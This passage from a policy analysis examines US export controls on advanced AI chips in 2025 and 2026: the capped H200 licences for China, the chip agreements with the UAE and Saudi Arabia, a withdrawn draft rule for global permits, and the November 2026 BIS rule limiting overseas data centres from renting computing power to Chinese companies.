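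AMD's approvals are hard to reconcile with the cap. The three in the table total 225,000 chips. If they were all MI325Xs, AMD would have needed to ship at least 450,000 to American customers, but the estimate CNAS used implies worldwide sales of about 73,000. AMD may have sold many more than that, some of the licenses may cover a different chip, or BIS may have approved more than the cap allows. Nvidia's approvals are easier to reconcile with it, because they came to at most about 655,000 chips, below CNAS's estimate of 850,000.

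Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that McGuire criticized BIS because more than 30 percent of the approved chips were for companies that the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Commerce replied that it had followed the January rule. McGuire's figure is correct for the current list, but the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD only in June, after the records end. Tencent had been on the list since January 2025, and its 150,000 chips were 17 percent of the total. The Pentagon's list is separate from BIS's Entity List, so being on it does not automatically prevent a sale.

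### Chips delivered and China's import limits

None of the approved chips had shipped by May 11. On July 14, Kessler told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). One reason was that Beijing had imposed its own limits.

According to CNAS, Chinese customs officers reportedly told shipping agents in January that H200s could not enter the country, and officials told technology companies to buy them only when necessary. Beijing published no formal ban, which let it tighten or loosen the restrictions without changing a law. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that by July, officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they might be able to buy limited numbers for training models. The officials wanted the companies to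 prefer Chinese chips for running models. China might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, less than a quarter of the number BIS had licensed by May.

James reports that China allowed the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, and that most of the chips each company could buy under its American license had to stay outside the mainland. In November, CNA reported that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. Another 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so licensed chips stored there would count toward the American cap even if Beijing had not yet let them onto the mainland.

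Nvidia's accounts suggest that it had sold far fewer. The company reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales of Hopper products to China for the quarter ending October 25. At $30,000 per chip, that is about 80,000 H200s. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* notes that the figure covers other Hopper products too. At the same price, the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $18 billion. Nvidia may not have recorded most of them as sales yet, or the anonymous sources may have overestimated the stockpile.

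Chinese demand remained strong. By the end of October, sellers on the unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards. These cards are less powerful and comply with the export rules, so the H200 cap does not cover them.

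On November 17, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. In early December, the company still told investors to expect no revenue from China. While sales lasted, Beijing's import limits had kept deliveries to the mainland well below the US cap, so 2026 offers little evidence of how the cap would work if China bought freely.

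### Bills in Congress

Some members of Congress wanted stricter limits written into law, where BIS could not change them. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, had proposed the GAIN AI Act in 2025 to give American companies the chance to buy AI chips before they could go to China. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that removed the act from that year's defense bill. McGuire notes that BIS borrowed heavily from the act when it required sellers to certify that American buyers would not lose out. The certification protects those buyers less than the act would have, because BIS depends on sellers to judge their own supply.

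Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, eleven days after Trump announced the H200 policy. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) reports that the original bill covered chips at least as capable as the H20. The bill would require BIS to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licenses, and Congress could block a license by passing a joint resolution in that time. The committee approved the bill 42 to 2 on January 21, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). In July, Banks added a version to the Senate's defense bill.

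The act came close to passing at the end of the year. House and Senate leaders agreed to include it in the final defense bill, and on December 3 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed, though both chambers still had to pass the package. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the administration had suggested changes to the act but not endorsed it.

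Eastland says the new version would ban sales of Blackwell-caliber chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, while *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a permanent ban on the most advanced chips. Either ban would prevent BIS from extending the 50 percent formula to the GB300, at least for a time. A ban that starts at Blackwell would still allow sales of the H200, because that chip belongs to the previous generation. If the final bill keeps the original 30-day review, Congress could also object to individual H200 licenses by joint resolution. But the president can veto a joint resolution, so blocking a sale he supports would usually take a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

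## Agreements with governments on large chip purchases

The United States has also made agreements with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, offering them large numbers of chips in return for security promises and investment in the United States. Exports of advanced chips to both countries had required licenses since 2023. Each country has a state-backed AI company that wants to buy the chips, G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Riyadh.

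### The announcements of May 2025

In May 2025, President Trump and the UAE's president unveiled plans in Abu Dhabi for a 5-gigawatt data center campus, beginning with 1 gigawatt. According to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus and American companies would operate the data centers. Only large US cloud companies and other approved providers could use the computing power, and the two governments would work together on know-your-customer checks. The UAE also promised to prevent diversion and bring its security regulations closer to American ones, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025).

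Neither government specified a number of chips. The summary in the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) mentions only the campus, a set of joint commitments and a working group to monitor them. The National (2025) reported an estimate by Lennart Heim of RAND that 5 gigawatts could support up to 2.5 million B200s. That many chips would have a combined TPP of 90 billion, about 114 times the UAE's cap under the AI Diffusion Rule.

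NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025), a Bloomberg story, reports that the United States planned to approve up to 500,000 advanced chips a year for the UAE, a fifth of them for G42. The annual figure came from unnamed officials. Before Trump's trip, the plan had at one point been for about 100,000.

For Saudi Arabia, Nvidia announced that it would supply Humain with 18,000 Blackwell chips at first and hundreds of thousands over five years.

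### The licenses that followed

Approvals were slower and smaller than the announcements suggested. Months after the visit, Commerce had issued no licenses, and Microsoft had almost run out of capacity in the UAE, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access*. In September 2025, Microsoft received licenses for GB300s equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992, so by that measure the licenses covered about 5,600 GB300s.

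In November, during the Saudi crown prince's visit to Washington, the US Department of Commerce approved the first large sales to the Gulf companies themselves. G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Reuters, in a report carried by KFGO, valued 35,000 of these chips at about $1 billion.

| Date | Buyer or site | Quantity | Status |
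|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | UAE, all buyers | Up to 500,000 chips a year | Reported plan |
| May 2025 | Humain | 18,000 chips, then hundreds of thousands over five years | Company plan |
| September 2025 | Microsoft in the UAE | Equivalent of 60,400 A100s | Licensed |
| By October 2025 | Oracle and other US companies in the UAE | Several billion dollars' worth | Licensed |
| November 2025 | G42 | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s | Licensed |
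| November 2025 | Humain | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s | Licensed |
| July 2026 | UAE government agencies, G42, Core42 and eight US companies | No published limit | No license needed |

At 54,000 TPP per chip, each of the November approvals came to 1.89 billion TPP, almost exactly what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let an approved national operator hold in one country in early 2026. That operator would have had to meet BIS's published data center standards. Commerce said only that G42 and Humain had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS was discussing with them. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) supports the exports and recommends that Commerce set out a clear roadmap for them and publicize these requirements.

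Humain has approval to buy only a small share of the chips it wants. It announced plans to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips on the day Commerce approved 35,000, while Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive* reports that it expects to need 400,000 over four years. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that Humain ordered about 27,000 more chips in October 2026. About 6,000 of them are B300s, due to begin arriving by the end of the year, and the rest are from Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin. Humain's expansion still depends on US export approvals.

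### Matching investment

The UAE agreed to pay for data centers in the United States as well as its own, but accounts of the terms differ. The White House said the UAE would invest in, build or finance American data centers "at least as large and as powerful" as those in the UAE. NDTV reports that the UAE must match the value of the chips it receives dollar for dollar. According to Tom's Hardware, licenses for Nvidia and its smaller competitor Cerebras required a dollar of investment in US AI infrastructure for every dollar the UAE spent on AI infrastructure at home.

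These versions could require quite different amounts of spending. Suppose the UAE builds a data center for $10 billion, including $6 billion for chips. It would have to spend another $6 billion to match only the chips, or another $10 billion to match the whole project. If it had to match the computing power, the amount would depend on what the same data center costs to build in Texas.

Tom's Hardware argues that such terms would double the price of American hardware for foreign buyers. This overstates the burden, because the buyer also gets a share in an American data center and whatever that share earns. The buyer must still raise twice as much capital, which is easier for a Gulf sovereign wealth fund than for most governments.

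It is also unclear how much extra investment the condition produces. In March 2025, two months before the AI agreement, the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. At the price Reuters estimated, 500,000 chips a year for ten years would cost about $143 billion, a tenth of that pledge. If investments under the pledge also count toward the matching requirement, the UAE may have promised little new investment.

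The UAE had not divided the $1.4 trillion into specific projects by October 2025. The UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership* (2026) reported that the UAE was significantly ahead of its first-year targets, but did not give the targets or the amount invested.

Matching serves one aim of the AI Diffusion Rule, which required American companies to keep at least half their computing power in the United States. If the UAE has to build as much in America as it builds at home, American construction can't fall behind growth in Abu Dhabi. But matching works only if the UAE pays for data centers that investors would not have built anyway, and it doesn't protect the chips in Abu Dhabi.

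### License-free access for named companies

In July 2026 BIS went further and dropped the license requirement for selected buyers in the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists them: government agencies, including the armed forces; the Emirati AI companies G42 and Core42; and Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries. The rule contains no quantity limit or investment requirement. In eight months, G42 had gone from an allowance of 35,000 chips to no published limit. Any remaining limit would have to come from the agreement between the two governments.

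The general bans on certain users and uses still apply. The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on April 6, 2027. To keep their status after that, the two companies must either apply for a new approval or become American companies, a condition BIS did not explain.

Other companies in the UAE still need a license, and the November 2026 rule on remote access also includes a license requirement for the country. These companies can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The committee that reviewed data centers under the 2024 program also included the Defense and Energy departments, and all its members had to agree. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* calls the new process "undefined", which makes it hard for a company to know what security it needs.

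BIS also plans to look favorably on license applications involving MGX, an Emirati company. MGX and G42 lead most of the UAE's AI projects in the United States, so the rule benefits two of the main Emirati investors.

### The draft rule of March 2026

Commerce considered extending this approach to the rest of the world. On February 26, 2026, it sent other agencies a draft rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation". Companies would have needed US permission for virtually all AI chip exports, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). The requirement would have covered exports to the 18 allies that the AI Diffusion Rule had mostly exempted.

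The draft based a buyer's obligations on the size of the purchase, measured in GB300s. The table converts each GB300 to 54,000 TPP.

| Size of purchase | TPP | Reported conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 GB300s | Up to 54 million | Quick review |
| More than 1,000, but fewer than 200,000 | Up to 10.8 billion | Permission before applying for a license, disclosure of business activities, possible inspections |
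| 200,000 or more, under one operator in one country | 10.8 billion or more | Talks between governments, security assurances, investment in US AI infrastructure |

Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters that, under the draft, small buyers could avoid a license if the seller monitored the chips and the buyer installed software that kept them from being linked into a larger cluster. Without such software, a company could place twenty small orders and combine the chips into a cluster of 20,000. Foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips would need assurances from their government, as the administration had already required of Saudi Arabia. US export control officials might also visit installations of up to 200,000 chips.

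Accounts differ on the conditions for the largest purchases. Alper and Nellis describe a requirement for investment or security guarantees, while Tom's Hardware lists both. If either had been enough, a government could have invested instead of giving security guarantees.

The draft's numbers were license thresholds, so a buyer could still get 250,000 GB300s if its government agreed to the terms. That purchase would have been about 17 times the country cap in the earlier AI Diffusion Rule, under which BIS would have refused most further sales to a country once it reached 790 million TPP, or twice that if its government gave assurances.

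Thresholds like these encourage buyers to stay just below them. At Reuters' price, 200,000 GB300s cost about $5.7 billion. If the investment requirement covered the whole purchase, a company with 199,999 chips could have to invest $5.7 billion if it bought one more. It could avoid this by building in two countries or sharing the project with another operator. *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (Fudan University, Shanghai, 2026) gives the example of Nscale, a British company that planned to supply Microsoft with 200,000 GB300s. If Nscale spread the chips across several European countries, it might not reach the top threshold in any of them.

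The thresholds would also have covered more projects as chips improved. After 17 months of progress at the recent rate, an order for about 100,000 new chips would reach the top threshold.

When Commerce ruled out a return to the AI Diffusion Rule on March 5, it said it was discussing how to formalize the approach of its Middle East agreements. Unlike the earlier rule, the draft had no country groups and no cap on sales. But it would have put more burdens on allies. Even a German company buying for its home market would have needed advance permission to buy more than 1,000 chips. People familiar with the draft told Reuters that it also seemed quite burdensome.

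Commerce withdrew the draft on March 13 without giving a reason (Freifeld, 2026), so the tiers never took effect. A former official thought the withdrawal reflected disagreements within the administration. According to Fudan, one White House official had already told Axios that the draft did not reflect Trump's position on export controls. After the withdrawal, an administration official said all discussions of the proposal had been preliminary, according to Bloomberg's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

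### The American AI Exports Program

Three days later, Commerce invited American companies to join a program to promote AI exports (US Department of Commerce, *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase*, 2026). The department's trade promotion agency runs the program separately from BIS. Groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages that combine chips, data storage, AI models, cybersecurity and applications. Some groups offer a complete package to any suitable buyer, while others form for a single deal and supply only the parts it needs. The Commerce Secretary chooses the groups after consulting other departments, including State and Energy.

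A foreign government can therefore buy a package that the US government has endorsed, without negotiating separately with a chipmaker, a cloud company and a model developer. According to Fudan, the US government selects the sellers under the program but doesn't limit how many chips a buyer or country can order. BIS still licenses chips separately, so a Saudi buyer would need BIS approval for any controlled chips in the package.

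### The case for bargaining

Bargaining lets the United States treat countries individually. The AI Diffusion Rule gave the UAE the same cap as Yemen, although the UAE had far larger data center plans and much more to offer in return. A negotiator can also ask for things that a general rule would not cover. Under the Biden administration, for example, G42 promised to unwind its ties with Huawei as part of a partnership with Microsoft. The two companies also signed a binding agreement, developed with the U.S. and UAE governments, on physical security, cybersecurity, export controls and customer checks.

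David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser in 2025, argued that a security agreement and inspections could easily prevent diversion, because AI hardware is too bulky to smuggle like diamonds in a briefcase (The National, 2025). This is reasonable for the theft of whole server racks, but it doesn't address Chinese companies renting the chips over a network. Sacks also said the vast majority of the UAE's chips would belong to American cloud companies. The Middle East Institute argues that the United States needs partners such as the Gulf states to keep its lead over China in total computing power.

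Sacks credited the policy with keeping China out of the Middle East. Huawei had tried to sell to the UAE, but according to NDTV it offered only a few thousand Ascend 910B chips and remote access to better systems in China. Some Trump administration officials took this as a sign that Huawei could not compete. If they were right, the United States could have asked for more in return when it raised its planned exports from 100,000 chips a year to 500,000. Some officials thought that it got too little and that the agreement's security conditions lacked detail.

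### The case against

Other critics opposed building so much in the Gulf. Senate minority leader Chuck Schumer warned that the agreement could undermine AI development in America. Christopher Chivvis and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, called moving data centers to a conflict-prone region "a major unforced error," The National (2025) reported. In October 2026 a Houthi attack on Riyadh's international airport killed at least 13 people, and guards and customer checks would not protect a data center from an attack like that.

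Negotiated terms can also change quickly. In mid-2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that allies could buy chips if approved American companies ran the data centers. By November, Commerce had approved direct sales to G42 and Humain. This uncertainty matters to customers. Amit Jain, whose American video company Luma AI planned to use Saudi data centers, told Semafor that Humain's approval had removed the biggest uncertainty.

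Outsiders cannot easily check whether the exports match the agreements. The UAE expects the first 500 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus to open by the end of 2026. Humain plans to fit about 6,000 B300s into 14 megawatts, and at that density 500 megawatts would support about 214,000. The G42 and Microsoft licenses, the only ones for the UAE with published quantities, cover about 41,000. Licenses for Oracle and others may account for much of the difference, but the public knows only that they were worth several billion dollars.

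Another problem is that the investment terms give the US government commercial reasons to approve a sale. A US official said the first licenses under the agreement came after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a matching amount. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official now at the Institute for Progress, thought the March draft could help stop diversion and make the largest data centers more secure, but he worried that the administration wanted to use worldwide licensing as leverage over allies. The same commercial incentives could weaken enforcement. If BIS found that G42 had broken its security conditions and cut off its chips, the United States might lose Emirati investment in its own data centers.

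## Limits on renting computing power to Chinese companies

Chinese companies that cannot buy advanced chips can rent them in other countries. The Gulf agreements dealt with this risk through customer checks at particular sites. Elsewhere, no US rule in force before November 2026 clearly limited how much computing power a data center could rent to Chinese companies.

### Computing power as a service

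As BIS tightened its controls on China in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips. An article in the National Law Review (2026) explains that companies were building data centers there to supply computing power to China. Smugglers probably moved some of the chips on to China, but customers who could rent computing power openly had less need for smuggled chips.

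Export controls cover goods, software and technology, but renting out a computer is a service. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that supplying computing capacity "would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider does not send the customer a controlled item. Cloud companies had relied on this understanding for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

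In May 2025, BIS told suppliers to treat training AI models for Chinese companies as a warning sign of possible work on weapons of mass destruction or for military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule*. A supplier that investigated and found an ordinary commercial customer could apparently still go ahead.

Renting also weakened the limits on direct sales. BIS will not review B300 sales to China case by case because the chip is too powerful, and every H200 sold to China counts toward the 50 percent cap. A Chinese company could instead rent B300s in Johor, and no cap applied to those chips.

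### The 12 million TPP threshold

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", a term introduced by an earlier executive order.

Under the rule, a seller needs a license to send advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to a data center outside the United States if it knows that the data center gives, or will give, companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. If Volvo, which has a Chinese majority owner, rented 300 B300s in Sweden to train driving software, the seller of the chips would need a license.

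Twelve million TPP is a small amount of computing power by current standards. A data center exceeds this limit with 758 H100s or 223 B300s. Nvidia sells its newest chips in racks of 72, and the National Law Review calculates that three GB300 racks stay just within the limit and a fourth exceeds it. At the price Reuters gave for the Gulf sales, 223 of these chips cost a little over $6 million. The limit is about a tenth of the rated computing power of the 25,000 A100s that trained GPT-4. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which BIS would have required permission for some training runs under the AI Diffusion Rule.

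WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and points out that the AI Diffusion Rule let a buyer import more than twice as much each year without a license. But that rule limited what a buyer could receive, regardless of who used the chips, while the new threshold counts only the computing power available to companies from D:5 countries and Macau. For example, a data center in Osaka can install 100,000 B300s without a license if all its customers are Japanese.

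The 12 million TPP threshold is not a cap, because BIS reviews applications above it case by case. An operator could apply to rent 50,000 B300s to Alibaba, and BIS could approve the application. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) takes case-by-case review to mean that BIS is open to issuing licenses, but notes that BIS has not explained how it will decide. BIS could approve or refuse nearly all applications without changing the rule.

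The review policy for rentals is more favorable than the one for direct purchases outside China. BIS starts from a presumption of denial if Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore wants to buy a single H200, but the new control requires only case-by-case review if a Singaporean data center wants to rent Alibaba 1,000 of them. BIS may have wanted to keep some influence over the computing power Chinese companies use, and it has more influence when a third party abroad owns the chips.

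### Chips already in place

The requirement depends on what the data center does, and its wording is not limited to the chips that a Chinese customer will use. If an operator already rents 800 H100s to ByteDance and orders ten more for a local university, its supplier would appear to need a license for those ten. An operator that rents above the threshold without permission therefore risks its supply of chips for every other customer.

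BIS also covers changes in how chips are used after delivery. If a data center imports its chips for German customers and later rents 1,000 H100s to Tencent, BIS treats this as a "transfer", even though the chips haven't moved. Whoever holds the chips must then get the license, even if another company imported them. American operators must comply too. The supplier must warn its customer about this at the time of sale, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

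US export rules normally exempt foreign-made products with only a small share of American content. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that companies cannot use this exemption for foreign-made servers containing American chips if they know about a restricted rental.

### The customer's customers

A chip seller cannot normally see who rents the machines it has sold. BIS therefore expects the seller to obtain information about the data center's customer checks and be able to hand it over. These checks must show whether companies or people in D:5 countries or Macau directly or indirectly own or control any customer.

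If the data center cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a restricted use, and the seller must resolve the doubt before it ships. This shifts the burden of proof considerably toward the seller. Under ordinary export rules, "knowledge" already includes awareness that a restricted use is highly probable, but BIS would still need evidence of that awareness. Under this presumption, an unanswered questionnaire may be enough.

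The checks have to go further than the data center's direct customers. If a Singaporean startup rents 400 B300s to train a model for Baidu, BIS counts this as computing power provided "for" a Chinese company, even though the data center has no contract with Baidu. The same applies if a customer helps with such training or provides AI models to a Chinese company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may need to rewrite their contracts to find out whom their customers serve, and that those customers may need to do the same with their own customers.

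Providing models could cover many kinds of services. For example, a European software company might rent chips in Ireland and sell a translation service to thousands of businesses, a few of them Chinese. BIS's explanation, read literally, might count all of the computing power the company rents, or only the part that serves the Chinese buyers. Even that part would be hard to calculate, because many customers share the same chips.

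Ownership raises a similar difficulty. The license requirement applies to companies with a parent in a listed country, while the checks cover any ownership or control. A Singaporean company with a 20 percent Chinese shareholder would therefore show up in the checks without clearly needing a license. BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from avoiding the rule through spinoffs and restructurings, and Holland & Knight thinks it may intend a broad reading of "ultimate parent" that includes control as well as ownership.

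### Recommender systems and the 90-day deadline

BIS exempted computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for a social media feed or products for an online shop. It reasoned that these do not pose the same threat to national security. For example, ByteDance could rent 20,000 H100s abroad only to rank videos without triggering the license requirement, as long as the supplier reported the arrangement to BIS.

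To qualify for the exemption, a system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for ranking, filtering or suggesting, and it cannot generate new content. ByteDance would lose the exemption if it also used the same chips to write advertisements. A cloud operator would notice only if it knew what the chips were doing, and many operators promise not to inspect their customers' work. The same hardware can also train language models, so a customer could switch from ranking videos to training a model the same day. US officials had the same trouble monitoring the use of exported supercomputers in the 1990s.

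Data center operators that were already renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that they must have the license by then, not just have applied. If BIS is slow, an operator that applied promptly could still miss the deadline. Legal 500 lists this among the issues BIS left unresolved.

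BIS did not define the "significant" volume of computing power that triggers the deadline, though it presumably meant 12 million TPP. It said operators who continue without a license would "face future export restrictions", which is less definite than a fine or an order to stop. Shipments already in transit when the rule took effect had a separate 30-day grace period.

### BIS's new reading of the 2023 rule

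BIS also announced that some of these rentals had needed a license all along. Since 2023, sellers have needed one to export advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS now maintains that this covers chips for a data center whose only or main remote user is such a company. It defines a main user as one with more than half of the data center's total computing power, a threshold that does not appear in the phrase "for an entity".

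The two controls overlap only partly, because one depends on quantity and the other on share. The table shows how they would apply to data centers outside the United States that each have one Chinese customer.

| Data center | Rented to the Chinese company | November 2026 control | 2023 control as BIS reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 600 H100s (9.5 million TPP, 60 percent) | No license | License |
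| 10,000 H100s | 500 H100s (7.9 million TPP, 5 percent) | No license | No license |
| 10,000 H100s | 2,000 H100s (31.7 million TPP, 20 percent) | License | No license |
| 10,000 H100s | 6,000 H100s (95 million TPP, 60 percent) | License | License |

BIS asked companies that had broken the older requirement to report themselves. Lawyers object that this makes the prohibition retroactive. The National Law Review notes that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention selling computing power as a service, and that BIS let companies believe they could sell it. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's account of past projects "contestable".

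BIS can reply that its old advice concerned the rental service, whereas the 2023 rule concerned the shipment of chips. A supplier who sent 5,000 H100s to Johor solely for Alibaba to use arguably exported them "for" Alibaba. That reading is fair, but it is hard to reconcile with BIS's May 2025 guidance. If a data center that mainly served a Chinese company already needed a license for its chips, BIS had little reason to present the rental only as a warning sign of military use.

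### Licenses for five more countries

The data center control does not stop anyone from smuggling chips out of the country where they arrived. To reduce smuggling, BIS added a license requirement for all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The requirement applies regardless of the buyer or the number of chips. Exports to about 40 other countries already required such a license.

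Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the license requirement if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Microsoft can therefore bring chips into Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian cloud company needs one even for a single server. The AI Diffusion Rule also favored large American companies over local ones, but it had an allowance for small orders, so the new rule is stricter for a Malaysian university. Microsoft still has to count the computing power it rents to Chinese companies, because the exemption does not apply to the data center control.

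Under separate terms for the UAE, most shipments there need a license, which BIS reviews under a presumption of approval. A shipment needs no license if the recipient and all the users are on the list of approved companies and agencies that BIS published in July. Even approved companies remain subject to the data center control, so G42 could not rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company without permission.

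The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026). BIS also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system, and threatened to put the companies involved on the Entity List. A week earlier, Malaysia's trade minister had said that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

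BIS dealt separately with Chinese companies that design their own chips and have them made at foreign factories. It gave factories and packaging companies fewer ways to show that an advanced chip falls outside the controls if the designer comes from a country where chip exports need a license. Holland & Knight points out that some Israeli designers will face immediate disruption as a result, although BIS did not accuse Israel of diversion.

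### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The same document formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had promised to rescind in May 2025. Until then, companies had been unsure which parts still counted. Holland & Knight and Morrison Foerster list what BIS removed and what it kept:

| Part of the AI Diffusion Rule | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|
| License requirement for the whole world | Removed |
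| Country groups and caps on countries and companies | Removed |
| Exceptions for allied companies and small orders | Removed |
| Approved status for data centers and its security standards | Removed |
| Control on exporting model weights | Removed |
| Exception for chip manufacturing | Kept |
| Worldwide reach over foreign-made chips that use US technology | Kept |

BIS presented the rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule as a formality following its May 2025 decision, when it had objected to the rule's burden on companies and damage to relations with other countries. It described the new data center control as "a logical extension of existing controls", since Chinese companies already needed licenses to buy the same chips. According to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), the AI Diffusion Rule required licenses everywhere to keep chips from moving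 from one destination to another, while BIS now concentrates on countries where it thinks diversion is likely and on customers it does not want served.

This change removes most of what the Polish government had objected to. A Polish company can buy any number of chips without a license if it keeps its Chinese customers below the threshold. BIS has also stopped trying to limit how much computing power friendly countries build for themselves. It does not require guards, vetted staff or protected model weights at a Polish data center, so the only security condition left there is about who the customers are.

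### Staying below the threshold

A Chinese company can rent 222 B300s from one operator without triggering the new control. If it did the same with twenty unrelated operators, it would have 4,440 chips, with about the same TPP as 15,000 H100s. BIS partly addresses this by adding up the computing power at "linked" data centers, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. An operator therefore cannot avoid the control by splitting 4,000 chips across twenty of its own connected buildings.

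Renting from unrelated operators is different because the operators may not know about one another. The customer would struggle to train one large model across twenty sites, since the chips must exchange data constantly and connections between sites are slow. It could still use the chips to run finished models or many small experiments. If the customer connected the sites itself, they might become "linked", but each operator would have to find out about the connection.

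TPP measures speed, so the threshold doesn't depend on how long a customer uses the chips. A company that rents 230 B300s for an hour exceeds it, while one that rents 220 for three years does not, although the second company gets about 25,000 times as much computing done. Leaving out duration makes the rule easier to apply at the moment of sale but a poor guide to what a customer can train. The number of new chips needed to exceed the threshold will also fall, reaching about 110 by spring 2028 at the rate of progress Del Sozzo and colleagues found.

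It is also unclear whether BIS counts customers separately or together. Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s from the same data center. Each has 4.7 million TPP, well below the 12 million threshold, but together they have 14.2 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer concludes that the rule does not settle this. A large cloud company's data centers around the world may all count as linked. If BIS also counts customers together, hundreds of small Chinese customers could exceed the threshold even though none of them has enough computing power to train an advanced model.

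Counting them together would stop a Chinese developer from getting around the rule by renting through several front companies, but it would also require licenses for a lot of harmless business. Morrison Foerster expects companies to raise this point before the comment period ends on January 19, 2027, and suggests that operators consider keeping computing power for Chinese customers separate from the rest.

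### Data centers in the United States

The new control would not require a license if Tencent moved its training to Virginia and rented 10,000 B300s there. BIS regulates exports, shipments between foreign countries, and transfers within a foreign country, but a chip in Virginia has not left the United States. The National Law Review notes that the rule consistently refers to foreign data centers.

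American sites are less worrying in some ways, because US officials can visit them without asking another government and courts can order an operator to cut off a customer. But if the danger is that a Chinese company will train a model useful to the armed forces, it makes no difference whether the chips are in Virginia or Johor. The gap exists mainly because BIS's legal authority is limited. The gap might send some Chinese business to American data centers, which would help their owners but defeat the purpose of the rule.

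### Reactions in Washington and Beijing

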